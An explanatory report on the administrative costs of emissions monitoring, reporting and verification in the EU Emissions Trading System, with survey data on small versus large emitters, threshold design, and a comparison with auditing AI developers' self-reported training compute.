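# Administrative costs of emissions monitoring, simplified rules for small emitters, and what they imply for AI compute audits

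## How emissions are monitored and checked, and why AI compute is compared with them

An emissions trading system caps the greenhouse gases that a group of companies may release and requires each company to hand over one tradable permit, called an allowance, for every tonne it emits. A tonne means a metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. The European Union has run such a system, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), since 2005. It covers power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies.

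Each year, companies in the EU's emissions trading system measure their emissions, report them and hire an outside firm to check the report. Regulators call this monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). The administrative cost covers staff time, outside fees and equipment, but not the price of allowances or the expense of cutting emissions. Per tonne of emissions, this cost is far higher for a small factory than for a large power station, so EU law has lighter rules for small emitters.

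A similar problem has appeared in AI regulation. Several laws impose duties on companies that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and the companies calculate their own totals. A government that wanted someone else to check those totals would have to decide how much checking to require, and from whom. Emissions regulators have been working on the same decision for two decades.

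### The compliance year

EU law calls a single industrial site an installation, and the company responsible for its emissions report the operator. A hypothetical food factory, for example, has gas-fired boilers with a combined capacity of 25 megawatts. The EU ETS covers it because its capacity is above the 20-megawatt threshold for sites that burn fuel. Over a year, the boilers run for the equivalent of 2,000 hours at full load and burn 5 million cubic metres of natural gas.

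Before the year begins, the operator needs a greenhouse gas permit from the competent authority, the public body that runs the system locally. The permit includes a monitoring plan, which sets out which meters staff read, what formula they apply, who double-checks the figures and how the company protects its records against tampering. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), the European Commission's rulebook for monitoring and reporting, normally requires the operator to attach evidence that its measurements are accurate enough and an assessment of what could go wrong as data pass from meter to report. The authority checks all this and approves the plan. The food factory's plan is short because the site has one fuel and one gas meter, and the operator rewrites it only when something changes, such as when a second fuel is added. The operator also opens an account in the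 Union Registry, which works much like an online bank account for allowances.

Monitoring runs from 1 January to 31 December. One way to do it is to put instruments in the chimney that continuously read the concentration of carbon dioxide and the flow of gas. Most sites that burn fossil fuel take the simpler course of calculating emissions from the fuel, which works because nearly all the carbon that goes into a boiler comes out as carbon dioxide. The formula appears in the European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a step-by-step guide for operators:

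emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the heat a unit of fuel gives off when burned. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of heat, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns, here taken as 1. At about 36 megajoules per cubic metre, the factory's 5 million cubic metres yield 180,000 gigajoules of heat. At 56.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, that makes about 10,100 tonnes.

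The 56.1 is the regulation's standard value for natural gas. The 36 is an assumption for this example, but a safe one. The regulation lists the heat content of natural gas by weight, at 48 gigajoules per tonne, which matches the 36 if a cubic metre of gas weighs 0.75 kilograms, and that is about right. The EU classes a site that emits under 25,000 tonnes a year as an "installation with low emissions", so the factory, at 10,098 tonnes, may use simplified monitoring.

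The regulation grades data quality in tiers, and larger sites must meet higher ones. The top tier for fuel quantity allows an uncertainty of 1.5 per cent either way, which would be about 150 tonnes at the food factory. For the calorific value and the emission factor, lower tiers allow published defaults, while the highest requires laboratory analysis, at least weekly for natural gas.

An operator may take its fuel figure from its own meter if it assesses the meter's uncertainty and checks the calibration results against the permitted limits at least once a year. It may also use its supplier's invoices, provided the two firms are independent of each other and the supplier's data are at least as good as its own. The gas bill suits a site like the food factory because the two parties who agree on the figure have opposite interests. The gas company wants payment for every cubic metre, and the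 factory will dispute any it did not receive.

After 31 December the operator fills in an annual emissions report and passes it to a verifier, an accredited independent firm that the operator chooses. The verifier depends on the operator for its fee, which is a weakness of the arrangement. To counter this, a national accreditation body decides which firms may verify which industries, hears complaints and can suspend or withdraw a firm's accreditation. Verifiers are busiest between January and March, and the European Commission advises operators to hire one well before mid-November.

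The verifier first studies the site and its monitoring plan, works out where errors are most likely, and then traces the data from the primary readings to the reported total, usually with a site visit. At the food factory, this might mean comparing a year of gas bills with the meter, redoing the multiplication, and walking round to look for equipment missing from the plan, such as a diesel generator. The operator must correct any misstatements and departures from the plan that the verifier finds.

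Operators must submit the verified report by 31 March, or earlier in some countries. Under the consolidated EU ETS Directive (EUR-Lex, 2024), an operator without a satisfactory report by the deadline cannot transfer allowances until it has one. The authority also estimates the missing emissions and must not underestimate them. It can spot-check verified reports too, and may inspect the site to see whether the meters match those in the plan.

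Finally, the operator must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions for the previous year by 30 September, according to the European Commission's compliance page, updated in July 2026. (The 2022 guide gives the old deadline, 30 April.) The food factory owes 10,098 allowances. If it surrenders only 10,000, it pays a penalty of €100 for each of the 98 tonnes not covered, or €9,800 before an annual adjustment for inflation, and it still owes the 98 allowances the following year. The authorities also publish its name.

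Monitoring protects other companies as well as catching cheats, because the cap applies to all the companies as a group. An operator that under-reports takes room under the cap that others have paid for. The European Commission's general guidance for installations, *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), sums up the aim with a slogan from the system's early days, "A tonne must be a tonne!"

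### Who pays, and why small sites feel it most

The operator pays for nearly everything: time spent on the plan and the report, meters and their calibration, any laboratory work, the verifier's fee and the allowances. Verifiers pay for their own accreditation and presumably pass the cost on to their clients. Public money covers the authority's staff, who approve plans, check reports and carry out inspections, and the directive lets governments spend income from allowance auctions on running the system. The Commission supplies templates and a free reporting tool, which save operators some work.

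Most of the operator's tasks must be done once for each site, however much it emits. Suppose a power station burns fifty times as much gas as the food factory, also through a single meter. Like the factory, it needs one monitoring plan, one annual report and one verifier, and its staff apply the same formula to bigger numbers. The power station must provide more accurate data, with more frequent analysis and a closer examination of its meter, so its costs will be higher, but they are unlikely to be fifty times higher. A large electricity company can also employ full-time emissions reporting staff, whereas at a food factory the job is more likely to fall to an engineer who has to relearn the rules each year.

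The monitoring rules already make some allowance for this. An operator can object that a more accurate method would cost an unreasonable amount, and the authority then weighs the cost against the benefit. For a better fuel meter, it calculates the benefit by multiplying the gain in accuracy by the fuel's annual emissions and a reference price for allowances. The same improvement is therefore worth ten times as much at a site with ten times the emissions, so the authority can require a refinery to buy a meter that it would let a small factory go without. The test applies only to the choice of monitoring method, so it doesn't reduce the fixed cost of having a plan and a verifier.

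### Training compute as a regulated quantity

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. The work consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a one followed by 25 zeros.

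Like emissions, training compute is usually calculated. A common rule of thumb for language models is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Two are used as the token passes through the model and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates from parameter count and dataset size that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens for a model with 405 billion parameters. Compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run. Epoch AI used hardware and duration to estimate 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.

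Training compute is calculated from tokens, parameters and chip-hours, much as the food factory's emissions are calculated from cubic metres and emission factors. The developer knows all of these inputs, but outsiders often don't. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above a 10^25 threshold. The method is very coarse compared with a fuel meter's 1.5 per cent, so the developer's own figure is the only precise one.

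That figure has legal weight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and a California law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Under both, developers determine for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. Neither law, as enacted, requires an accredited third party to confirm the compute figure, as a verifier does for emissions. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, which resembles the spot checks of an emissions authority. An outside audit of a developer's safety practices would not necessarily confirm the figure, since the auditor could finish it without opening the training logs. Newer AI rules may go further than these two laws.

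The argument for borrowing from emissions monitoring is that in both fields a company calculates a physical quantity from its own records, the law attaches burdens to the result, and the company gains if the result is low. But companies must surrender an allowance for every tonne they emit, so an error matters anywhere on the scale, while an error in training compute changes a developer's legal position only near a threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed a 10^25 threshold even if it were ten times too high. Its estimate for Mistral Large is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a figure 10% lower would fall below that threshold.

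Also, only some AI developers have an equivalent of the gas bill. A developer that rents its chips can show an auditor the cloud provider's invoice. Epoch AI used similar evidence when it estimated Mistral's training compute from the known cost of training and a cloud provider's rental prices. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside supplier whose records could be checked.

Two questions about emissions monitoring also apply to AI compute audits. The first is how demanding the audit should be for models of different sizes, and in particular whether a developer barely over the compute threshold should face the same audit as one at forty times the threshold. The second is how many companies would be audited. If the threshold covers only a few very rich firms, the cost of an audit hardly matters to them. A lower threshold could include start-ups and university laboratories,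 and a fixed audit fee would burden them much as the verifier's bill burdens the food factory.

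## What monitoring and verification cost per tonne

Published estimates of the administrative cost per tonne differ widely. Early surveys in Ireland, the UK and Germany put the average cost of monitoring, reporting and verification in the EU ETS at €0.04 to €0.08 a tonne. The median cost that Swedish companies reported for 2012 was €1.31. Much of the gap comes from how researchers average the answers, and some of it from what they count as a cost.

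### Turning hours into money

Companies rarely keep a separate account of what a regulation costs them. Much of the cost is staff time, which the payroll records as ordinary salary, so researchers have to ask. The usual method is the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to estimate how much paperwork their own rules cause. The researcher lists every task that a rule requires, finds out who does it, how long it takes and how often, and converts the time into money:

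cost of a task = hours × hourly wage × times per year + outside fees

Talbot (2016), in *Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III*, used this method in a government survey of UK companies, which were then in the EU ETS. Talbot took wages from official earnings statistics and added 30 per cent for overheads. An hour of a director's time came to £67.51, a senior manager's to £49.83, a middle manager's to £36.18 and an administrator's to £13.39. Suppose an engineer at the food factory earns a middle manager's wage and spends three hours a month recording the gas meter. The task costs 3 × £36.18 × 12, or £1,302 a year.

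The factory might have recorded its meter anyway, to check its gas bills. Costs that a company would have had without the rule do not belong in the total, so Talbot asked operators to estimate, task by task, what share they would have incurred in any case. If the food factory estimates half, the rule's cost for meter readings is £651. King, Pye and Davison (2010) made the same deduction in an earlier survey, *Assessing the cost to UK operators of compliance*, because some UK plants already reported similar data to other climate and pollution schemes. They admitted that operators would not find the overlap easy to estimate. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a company would have done without the rule.

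A company joining the system has to read the rules, register, apply for a permit and set up its monitoring. According to Talbot, the average UK plant in the main scheme spent £13,170 on these one-off tasks, then £17,683 a year plus £2,886 in annual fees to the regulator. Charging all the set-up to the first year gives a cost of £33,739 for that year, while spreading it over the eight years of the trading phase gives £22,214 a year. The first figure is about 50% higher than the second, although both come from the same plants' answers.

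### What UK plants paid

King and colleagues asked the operators of all the UK's roughly 900 installations for their 2009 costs and received answers covering 178. The average was £16,400 a year, or £21,000 with regulators' fees and one-off costs. Four in five plants spent less than £15,000 and the median was about £11,000, but a few refineries and large power stations raised the average. Refineries spent about £125,000 a year before fees, mainly on sampling and analysing fuel, calibrating meters and verification.

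Plants emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year paid about £0.04 a tonne for monitoring and verification, while those emitting under 25,000 paid more than £1. These small plants made up nearly 60 per cent of all plants and bore about 20 per cent of the cost, but produced only 2 per cent of the emissions.

Talbot ran a similar survey of 2014 costs in the winter of 2015–16. The analysis covered 186 of the 763 plants in the main scheme. Only 51 could be compared by size, because companies with several plants were free to send one answer for all of them. The costs below are for the first year of a trading phase and include set-up.

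| Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Plants | Average cost | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 | 18 | £17,752 | £2.83 |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 9 | £18,449 | £0.59 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 15 | £36,441 | £0.34 |
| Over 500,000 | 9 | £30,471 | £0.03 |

A plant in the top band emits at least twenty times as much as one in the bottom band, but its administrative costs are less than twice as high. The food factory, at 10,098 tonnes, would pay £1.76 a tonne if its bill matched the bottom band's average. The band's figure is higher, at £2.83 a tonne, because some of its plants emit much less than the food factory.

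Each band contains so few plants that the differences in average cost are not statistically significant, so the largest plants may not pay less than the medium-sized ones. The two UK surveys disagree on this point. King and colleagues put the total for plants over 500,000 tonnes at £89,500 a year, nearly three times Talbot's figure. Cost per tonne falls with size either way, because even if the largest plants in Talbot's table paid three times what they reported, their cost would be only about £0.09 a tonne.

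The table overstates what a small plant pays in an ordinary year because it includes set-up costs, which were about two fifths of the average first-year bill in the main scheme. If the same share applied to small plants, their cost per tonne in later years would be about two fifths lower, but still well over £1.

### Why averages run from €0.04 to more than €1

In a hypothetical emissions trading system with ten plants, nine emit 10,000 tonnes a year each and the tenth emits 5 million. If every plant pays €20,000 a year for monitoring, reporting and verification, each small plant pays €2 a tonne and the large one pays €0.004.

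Together the ten plants pay €200,000 for 5.09 million tonnes, or €0.04 a tonne. The median plant pays €2 a tonne, and the simple average of the ten plants' figures is €1.80. The €0.04 figure weights each plant by its emissions, so it is the right one for a finance ministry estimating how much administration adds to the cost of the whole system. For the manager of a small plant, it is too low by a factor of about fifty.

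Talbot published two averages of cost per tonne from the same UK survey. The mean of the plants' individual costs per tonne was £1.73, about twelve times the £0.14 found by dividing total cost by total emissions.

King and colleagues' figure of £0.07 a tonne for the whole UK should be compared with Talbot's £0.14, because both divide total cost by total emissions. The remaining difference is mostly set-up costs, without which Talbot's figure would be about £0.08. The two surveys also agree closely on the cost of the whole system. Multiplying Talbot's average yearly costs and fees by the number of plants, including those that had moved to lighter rules for small emitters, gives about £17.2 million for 2014, while King and colleagues estimated between £17.1 million and £18.8 million for 2009.

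The Swedish median of €1.31 is more comparable to the £1.73, since it describes the company in the middle of the list. It comes from a 2013 survey sent to all 379 Swedish companies subject to the EU ETS, a national carbon tax or both. Of these, 130 replied, and the €1.31 describes those subject to both. The median is a better guide than the mean because a few of them had high costs and very low emissions, which made the mean almost meaningless.

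Estimates also vary because some are per company and others per installation. Swedish companies in the EU ETS owned about three installations each, and a company's bill covers them all. King and colleagues mention a UK audit office survey in which companies reported spending about £35,000 a year on monitoring, reporting and verification, far above the usual figure for a single plant. Estimates also differ in which costs they include. The Swedish €1.31 leaves out equipment, while Talbot's figures include equipment and regulators' fees.

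Costs may also have risen as companies hired staff to handle rules they had at first met with little preparation, which would help explain why estimates from the system's early years are so low. The UK evidence only weakly supports this. The average yearly cost before fees rose from £16,400 in 2009 to £17,683 in 2014, but by then many of the smallest, lowest-cost plants had left the main scheme, which would have raised the average anyway.

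### How cost grows with emissions

If the administrative cost were completely fixed, cost per tonne would halve every time emissions doubled. If it were proportional to emissions, cost per tonne would be the same for everyone. Actual costs fall between these cases, and where they fall affects incentives as well as fairness. A fixed cost gives a company that stays in business no reason to change its emissions, but a cost that grows with every tonne works like a small surcharge on the price of allowances.

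Heindl (2017), in *The Impact of Administrative Transaction Costs in the EU Emissions Trading System*, used several years of data on German companies and found that costs differed greatly by company type and size, with considerable economies of scale. Among larger companies, costs depended on annual emissions. Companies with fewer than 250 employees and companies with low emissions both had far higher average costs than larger ones. Among firms surveyed in Ireland during the system's early years, the smallest emitters also had the highest cost per tonne.

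The Swedish answers give an idea of the shape of the curve. A regression that also took account of turnover, number of employees, number of plants and whether the company was in the energy sector gave these results for the EU ETS:

- Going from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year raised a company's cost by about 4.1 per cent.
- Going from 500,000 to 510,000 tonnes raised it by about 2.4 per cent.

The cost of monitoring and verification rises with emissions, but each extra 10,000 tonnes adds a smaller percentage to it than the last. Doubling a small company's emissions nearly halves its cost per tonne. At 500,000 tonnes, another 10,000 tonnes raises emissions by 2 per cent and cost by 2.4 per cent, so the cost per tonne barely changes.

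The fitted curve for total cost peaks at about 1.2 million tonnes and then falls. Talbot found a similar dip at the top of the UK range and suggested that large emitters are more likely to already have advanced monitoring systems. But Talbot had only nine plants in that band, and the Swedish survey reached very few companies of that size. The dip could easily come from who happened to reply or from the equation the researchers fitted.

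### What the money goes on

Talbot attributed £4,696 of the average yearly bill of £17,683 in the UK's main scheme to monitoring, £4,354 to maintaining the monitoring and reporting systems, and £3,925 to verification. Writing the annual report cost £784, and surrendering and trading allowances cost £617, not counting the allowances themselves. The rest went on tasks such as planning improvements, storing records and telling the regulator about changes at the site.

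Outside firms received more than half of the money. The company's own staff cost £7,048, which at Talbot's wage rates is about 207 hours, or five working weeks. Most of that was a middle manager's time. Administrators did very little of the work, probably because checking data takes someone who knows the plant.

Verifiers and other outside firms took three quarters of the verification cost, and their fees are not much lower for small clients. King and colleagues found that verification and the regulator's annual fee together made up more than 80 per cent of the total cost for UK plants emitting under 25,000 tonnes in 2009. For the largest emitters, the main cost was gathering emissions data, above all sampling and analysing fuel. Cheaper verification would therefore help small plants most, and less frequent fuel sampling would help large ones.

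Some companies in Sweden had to report under both the national carbon tax and the EU ETS. The tax falls on firms that import, store or sell fuel. They file monthly records with the tax agency and don't have to hire a verifier. The agency audits firms at random and carries out further audits when it suspects a mistake. Companies subject to both systems spent an average of 33.8 working days a year on the tax and 51.4 on the EU ETS. Including outside fees and staff time, the median cost was €0.26 a tonne under the tax, a fifth of the €1.31 under the EU ETS. Payments to outside firms made up 6 per cent of the cost under the tax and 39 per cent under the EU ETS.

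Staff time alone was also lower under the tax, so verification does not explain the whole gap. Fuel is easier to track at the point of sale, and the tax agency doesn't require an EU-style monitoring plan. Weak checking also does more damage in a trading system than under a tax. If companies under-report emissions in a trading system, they need fewer allowances, and the lower demand reduces the price for everyone. Under a tax, the rate stays the same whatever other companies report.

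Plants with similar emissions can have very different costs because some sites are more complex to monitor. In Talbot's main-scheme data, the cheapest plant reported £3,587 for the first year and the most expensive £102,569. A site with one gas meter has little to measure, whereas a chemical works may burn several fuels, including by-products whose carbon content varies from week to week. Offshore installations such as oil rigs reported an average of £55,075, more than twice the £24,908 on land, partly because fitting and calibrating a meter at sea is difficult. The sample included only six offshore installations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

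One unusual site can also distort the average for an industry. Large power stations in the 2009 survey appeared to spend an average of £60,900 a year, but one operator had reported very expensive fuel sampling. Without that operator's sampling costs, the average was about £25,000. King and colleagues kept the costs in, reasoning that operators who had not replied might have similar costs.

Most sites have a few small sources of emissions besides the main fuel, such as an emergency diesel generator. EU rules call a group of them "de minimis" if together they account for less than 2 per cent of the site's emissions, up to 20,000 tonnes. In Talbot's survey, these sources accounted for £2,333 of the £4,696 that the average plant spent on monitoring, and for 16 per cent of the cost of maintaining systems. Some operators said this was because staff had to collect the data by hand, while readings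 from the main meters were easier to automate.

A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes, including 2,000 from minor sources, and spends the average amount on monitoring would pay about £0.02 a tonne to monitor its main fuels and £1.17 a tonne to monitor its minor sources. A 25 per cent error in the minor sources would be 500 tonnes, or half of one per cent of the plant's total. Talbot recommended exempting minor sources. Some of the answers are hard to take at face value, however, such as one operator's claim that minor sources accounted for more than 97 per cent of its entire compliance cost.

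### Regulators' fees

UK authorities recovered at least part of their own costs through an annual charge on operators. In 2014 this charge, including fees for permit changes, averaged £2,886 in the main scheme, or about 14 per cent of a plant's yearly bill. Plants on the lighter rules paid almost as much, £2,676. The main-scheme average comes to £0.29 a tonne for a site emitting 10,000 tonnes and less than a tenth of a penny a tonne for one emitting 5 million.

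Fees made up a larger share of costs in the 2009 survey. King and colleagues found that they averaged nearly a quarter of the total, and more at small plants. They also cited a 2008 European Commission estimate that authorities spent €3,000 to €10,000 per site each year. A fee of £2,886 would cover little more than the lower end of that range, so taxpayers probably paid for some of the oversight of complicated sites.

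Studies that leave out fees understate what small operators pay, and surveys differ in whether they include them. The Swedish figures count staff time and payments to consultants and verifiers. King and colleagues gave one average without fees and one with them. Talbot included fees in the totals but left them out when comparing in-house and outside work, because the fee was a fixed assumption rather than a figure reported by operators.

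### The newest figures, from the Netherlands

The research firm Panteia studied the regulatory burden of the EU ETS for the Dutch climate ministry. Its report, *Onderzoek regeldruk Europese emissiehandelssysteem* (2025), estimated that this burden cost the country's 326 fixed installations about €21 million in 2024. Companies spent €11.6 million of this on their own staff and €9.4 million on outside help. The estimate is based on interviews and a survey covering 89 installations.

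That is an average of about €64,000 per installation, far more than the £22,214 a year that Talbot calculated for the UK. Ten years of rising wages would account for some of the increase, and the Netherlands has several large refineries and chemical plants, which tend to have the highest bills. There are also more rules now. Panteia listed twenty separate duties for fixed installations in 2024, from keeping up with new legislation to preparing for inspections. Five of them apply only to companies that receive free allowances or want to.

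Governments give many factories part of their allowances free, based on what they produce. Since 2021, plants that receive free allowances have needed a second monitoring plan, covering production data, and a second verified report each year. The authority adjusts the allocation when average output over two years moves more than 15 per cent from its historic level. In Talbot's UK survey, free allocation appeared mainly as a one-off task at the start of the trading phase, costing around £2,200 on average. In the Dutch measurement, it was one of the three largest costs, alongside measuring emissions and having the annual report verified.

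The Dutch total is a poor estimate of what it costs to measure and check emissions because it includes the work of claiming free allowances. A plant needs production data for that claim, but not to work out how many allowances it owes. Operators still have to pay for this work if they want the free allowances, and the same staff and consultants often handle both the claim and the emissions monitoring. Companies told Panteia that the two sets of documents overlapped and that they would like to combine them.

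The Dutch respondents' complaints were similar to those of UK operators. They considered yearly verification excessive for sites whose operations hardly change, such as data centres whose only emissions come from backup generators. They also found that the authority's checks sometimes repeated the verifier's. They pay nothing, however, for a simple registry account.

Shipping companies joined the EU ETS in 2024. Panteia estimated that the first year cost the Dutch shipping sector about €3.5 million, or around €120,000 per company, based on replies from 17 of its 29 companies. This includes setting up a monitoring plan for each ship, which should not recur on the same scale. The six airlines based in the Netherlands spent a total of about €1.9 million. A larger airline typically had the equivalent of two full-time employees on the task, who spent about a third of their time preparing documents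 to prove that its sustainable fuel qualified.

### How far to trust the surveys

Most companies did not answer these surveys. The replies covered 20 per cent of UK installations in 2009 and about a quarter in 2014, 34 per cent of Swedish companies, and 27 per cent of Dutch installations. Talbot had usable answers from only 5 of the 55 airlines in the UK that had to follow the full rules.

The survey estimates may be too high, because the people who resent red tape most may be the most likely to reply. But King and colleagues pointed out that the estimates could also be too low, because the companies under the greatest strain might have had no time to fill in a questionnaire. They could not tell which effect was stronger. Industry associations encouraged their members to take part in the UK surveys, and those members knew that the government was looking for rules to simplify.

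The answers are estimates. Few companies log the hours they spend on emissions reporting, and respondents who answered in January had to recall a full year that had ended twelve months earlier. Talbot's team telephoned operators whose figures looked odd and dropped the answers it could not resolve, which removed 23 plants from the main-scheme data. Even so, the average first-year cost of £33,739 had a margin of error from £23,570 to £43,908.

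The wage rates introduce a smaller error. Talbot used the same hourly rate for a brickworks director and an oil company director, which probably overstates costs at small firms and understates them at large ones. The effect is slight because directors did little of the yearly work in the main scheme.

None of these problems is nearly large enough to explain the gap in cost per tonne between small and large emitters. Even if the smallest UK plants had reported twice their true costs, they would still have paid about £1.40 a tonne, nearly fifty times as much as the largest. The surveys are much less reliable for estimating the exact cost at a particular size. Eighteen answers spread across all plants below 25,000 tonnes cannot show whether a plant emitting 20,000 tonnes pays £0.60 or £1.20 a tonne.

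The detailed comparisons by size are also old, dating from 2009, 2012 and 2014. The UK has since left the EU ETS and set up its own system. Online portals have replaced many of the forms that operators once filled in by hand, while the duties attached to free allowances have multiplied. The rules may soon change again, because in July 2026 the European Commission proposed a further revision of the EU ETS and a regulation to simplify monitoring, reporting and verification for shipping.

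## Where to draw the line between large and small emitters

A government that wants to spare small sites has to decide how small is small. The answer depends on how quickly cost per tonne falls as a site grows, which a simple formula describes:

cost per tonne = F/e + v

The administrative cost per tonne is F/e + v, where F is the fixed yearly cost, e is yearly emissions in tonnes, and v is the cost added by each tonne. F includes the monitoring plan and the verifier's minimum fee. Extra fuel samples count towards v, as did the levy Germany charged on each allowance to fund its emissions trading authority. As e rises, F/e approaches zero and the cost per tonne approaches v.

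Betz, Sanderson and Ancev (2009), in *In or Out*, a study of which sites an emissions trading system should cover, estimated yearly costs from Irish surveys, German interviews and the German authority's budget. Excluding set-up and trading costs, they put the total at about €21,000 for a site emitting under 20,000 tonnes, €35,000 for one emitting between 20,000 and 1.7 million, and €82,000 for anything larger. Setting F at €20,000 and v at three cents a tonne roughly reproduces all three figures, giving €20,300 at the food factory's 10,098 tonnes, €35,000 at 500,000 tonnes and €80,000 at 2 million. The fit is good enough for comparing sites of different sizes but not for predicting any one site's costs.

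The table compares the results with the average allowance price in 2024, which *Trends and projections in the EU-ETS in 2025* (Nissen, Cludius et al., 2025) puts at €64.76.

| Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Yearly administrative cost | Cost per tonne | Share of 2024 allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | €20,075 | €8.03 | 12% |
| 10,098 (the food factory) | €20,303 | €2.01 | 3% |
| 25,000 | €20,750 | €0.83 | 1.3% |
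| 1,000,000 | €50,000 | €0.05 | 0.08% |

The food factory pays €2.01 per tonne, forty times as much as the plant emitting a million tonnes, but this is still small compared with the current price of an allowance. In 2013, when an allowance cost €4.33 on average, €2.01 would have added 46 per cent to the cost. Much of the argument over small emitters dates from the years when allowances were cheap.

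Carbon prices were higher in 2025 than in 2024, then fell by 29 per cent over three months in early 2026, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Administrative costs have probably risen. If F were €60,000, close to Panteia's broader Dutch average, the food factory would pay €5.97 a tonne, or 9 per cent of the 2024 price.

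### The coverage curve

Coverage is the share of total emissions that falls under a rule. A coverage curve shows how that share grows as installations are added in order, from the largest emitter to the smallest. The curve climbs steeply while the big power stations and steelworks are added, then flattens. A threshold sets how far down that order the rule applies.

The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) gives the official count for 2024: 8,704 power, heat and industrial installations, which together emitted 1,033 million tonnes. It sorts the sites into size bands but doesn't give the emissions of each band. Because 4,872 of the sites each emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, together they cannot have emitted more than 122 million tonnes, or 11.8 per cent of the total.

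Their real share is certainly much lower, because most of them emit far less than the top of their band. Fifteen countries have removed 621 small installations from the system. These emitted 3.5 million tonnes, an average of about 5,600 each. Betz and colleagues found that the smaller half of all installations produced under 1.4 per cent of emissions in 2005, an average of at most 6,000 tonnes a site. If the small sites still in the system average between 5,600 and 10,000 tonnes, their share is 3 to 5 per cent.

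For the two middle bands, the estimates below assume averages of 35,000 and 160,000 tonnes, and the largest sites account for the rest.

| Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Installations | Share of installations | Share of emissions: possible range | Share of emissions: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 | 4,872 | 56% | up to 12% | 3–5% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 1,314 | 15% | 3–6% | 4–5% |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 1,951 | 22% | 9–69% | about 30% |
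| Over 500,000 | 567 | 7% | 27–87% | just over 60% |

The largest 567 sites account for a little over 60 per cent of emissions. The largest 2,518 account for more than 90 per cent, and the largest 3,832 for at least 95 per cent. The remaining 4,872 sites, more than half of the total, add the last few percentage points. The split between the two largest size bands is uncertain, but the small contribution of the smallest sites is not. A threshold of 25,000 tonnes would cover at least 88 per cent of emissions even if every site below it emitted 24,999 tonnes.

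Counts of small sites vary by source. Verified data for 2025 covered 7,064 fixed installations with recorded emissions, according to El Estrecho Digital's *EU ETS emissions fall by 1.3% in 2025* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions. If part of the gap between them is sites that hold a permit but emitted nothing, the bottom band's share of emissions is nearer 3 per cent than 5.

With the F and v used above, administration for all 8,704 sites costs about €205 million a year. Dropping the 4,872 smallest would save just under €100 million of that. But the 27 to 49 million tonnes they emit would be worth €1.8 billion to €3.2 billion in allowances at the 2024 price, so whether to drop them depends on what would happen to those emissions once nobody was checking.

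### What checking a site is worth

The test is easy to state. A site belongs in the system if checking it is worth more than it costs. Betz and colleagues gave it a precise form by asking what would happen to the site otherwise. Their alternative to the market was an ordinary emissions standard, which tells each site how much it may emit:

net benefit of including a site = total cost under the standard − total cost in the market

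Each total includes what the company spends on cutting emissions and what it and the regulator spend on administration. A site under a standard still has to measure its emissions and have them checked, so Betz and colleagues estimated that administration would cost a small site about €14,000 a year, compared with €21,000 in the market. They had no published data on the cost under a standard, so they deducted items such as brokers' fees and registry costs from the market figure.

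On these numbers, including a small site is worthwhile if trading saves only the extra €7,000 in paperwork. Suppose a standard forced the food factory to cut 300 tonnes at €90 each while allowances cost €65. In the market, the factory would buy 300 allowances instead, and someone else would make the cut for €65 a tonne or less. That would save at least €7,500, just enough to cover the extra paperwork.

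Betz and colleagues ran this comparison for 24 representative sites, four sizes in each of six industries, and for yearly emissions cuts of between 1 and 10 per cent. Covering every site was always more expensive than covering a selection. With a cut of 3 per cent a year, only 3 of the 24 were worth including. Deeper cuts made more sites worth including, because the gap between cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions widened while the administrative cost stayed the same. Refineries, steelworks and cement plants were the most likely to be worth including, while small combustion plants, glassworks and paper mills mostly were not. Twenty-four sites are a weak basis for choosing a threshold in tonnes, but the finding that a stricter cap justifies covering more sites doesn't depend on the exact figures.

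For anyone designing a checking regime, a larger problem with the model is that it assumes sanctions make every company comply fully. It therefore treats accurate reports as given and counts only the gains from trade as a benefit of monitoring. In practice, much of the value of monitoring comes from making the reports accurate.

Part of that value is that emitters pay the correct amount. At €64.76 an allowance, a year of administration at the food factory pays for itself if it prevents the factory from leaving out 314 tonnes, or 3.1 per cent of its emissions. At the plant emitting a million tonnes, it only has to prevent an error of 772 tonnes, or 0.08 per cent. These percentages match those in the first table because both are the cost per tonne divided by the allowance price. An honest engineer working from a gas bill is unlikely to be wrong by 3 per cent, but the uncertainty of a large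 plant's fuel meter is greater than 0.08 per cent.

The allowance price is only a proxy for the harm, however. The money a factory keeps by under-reporting is a transfer from the government or other companies. The loss to society is the damage from the extra tonne that the cap was supposed to prevent, and economists disagree widely about how large that damage is. Sites also over-report by accident, which does not harm the climate.

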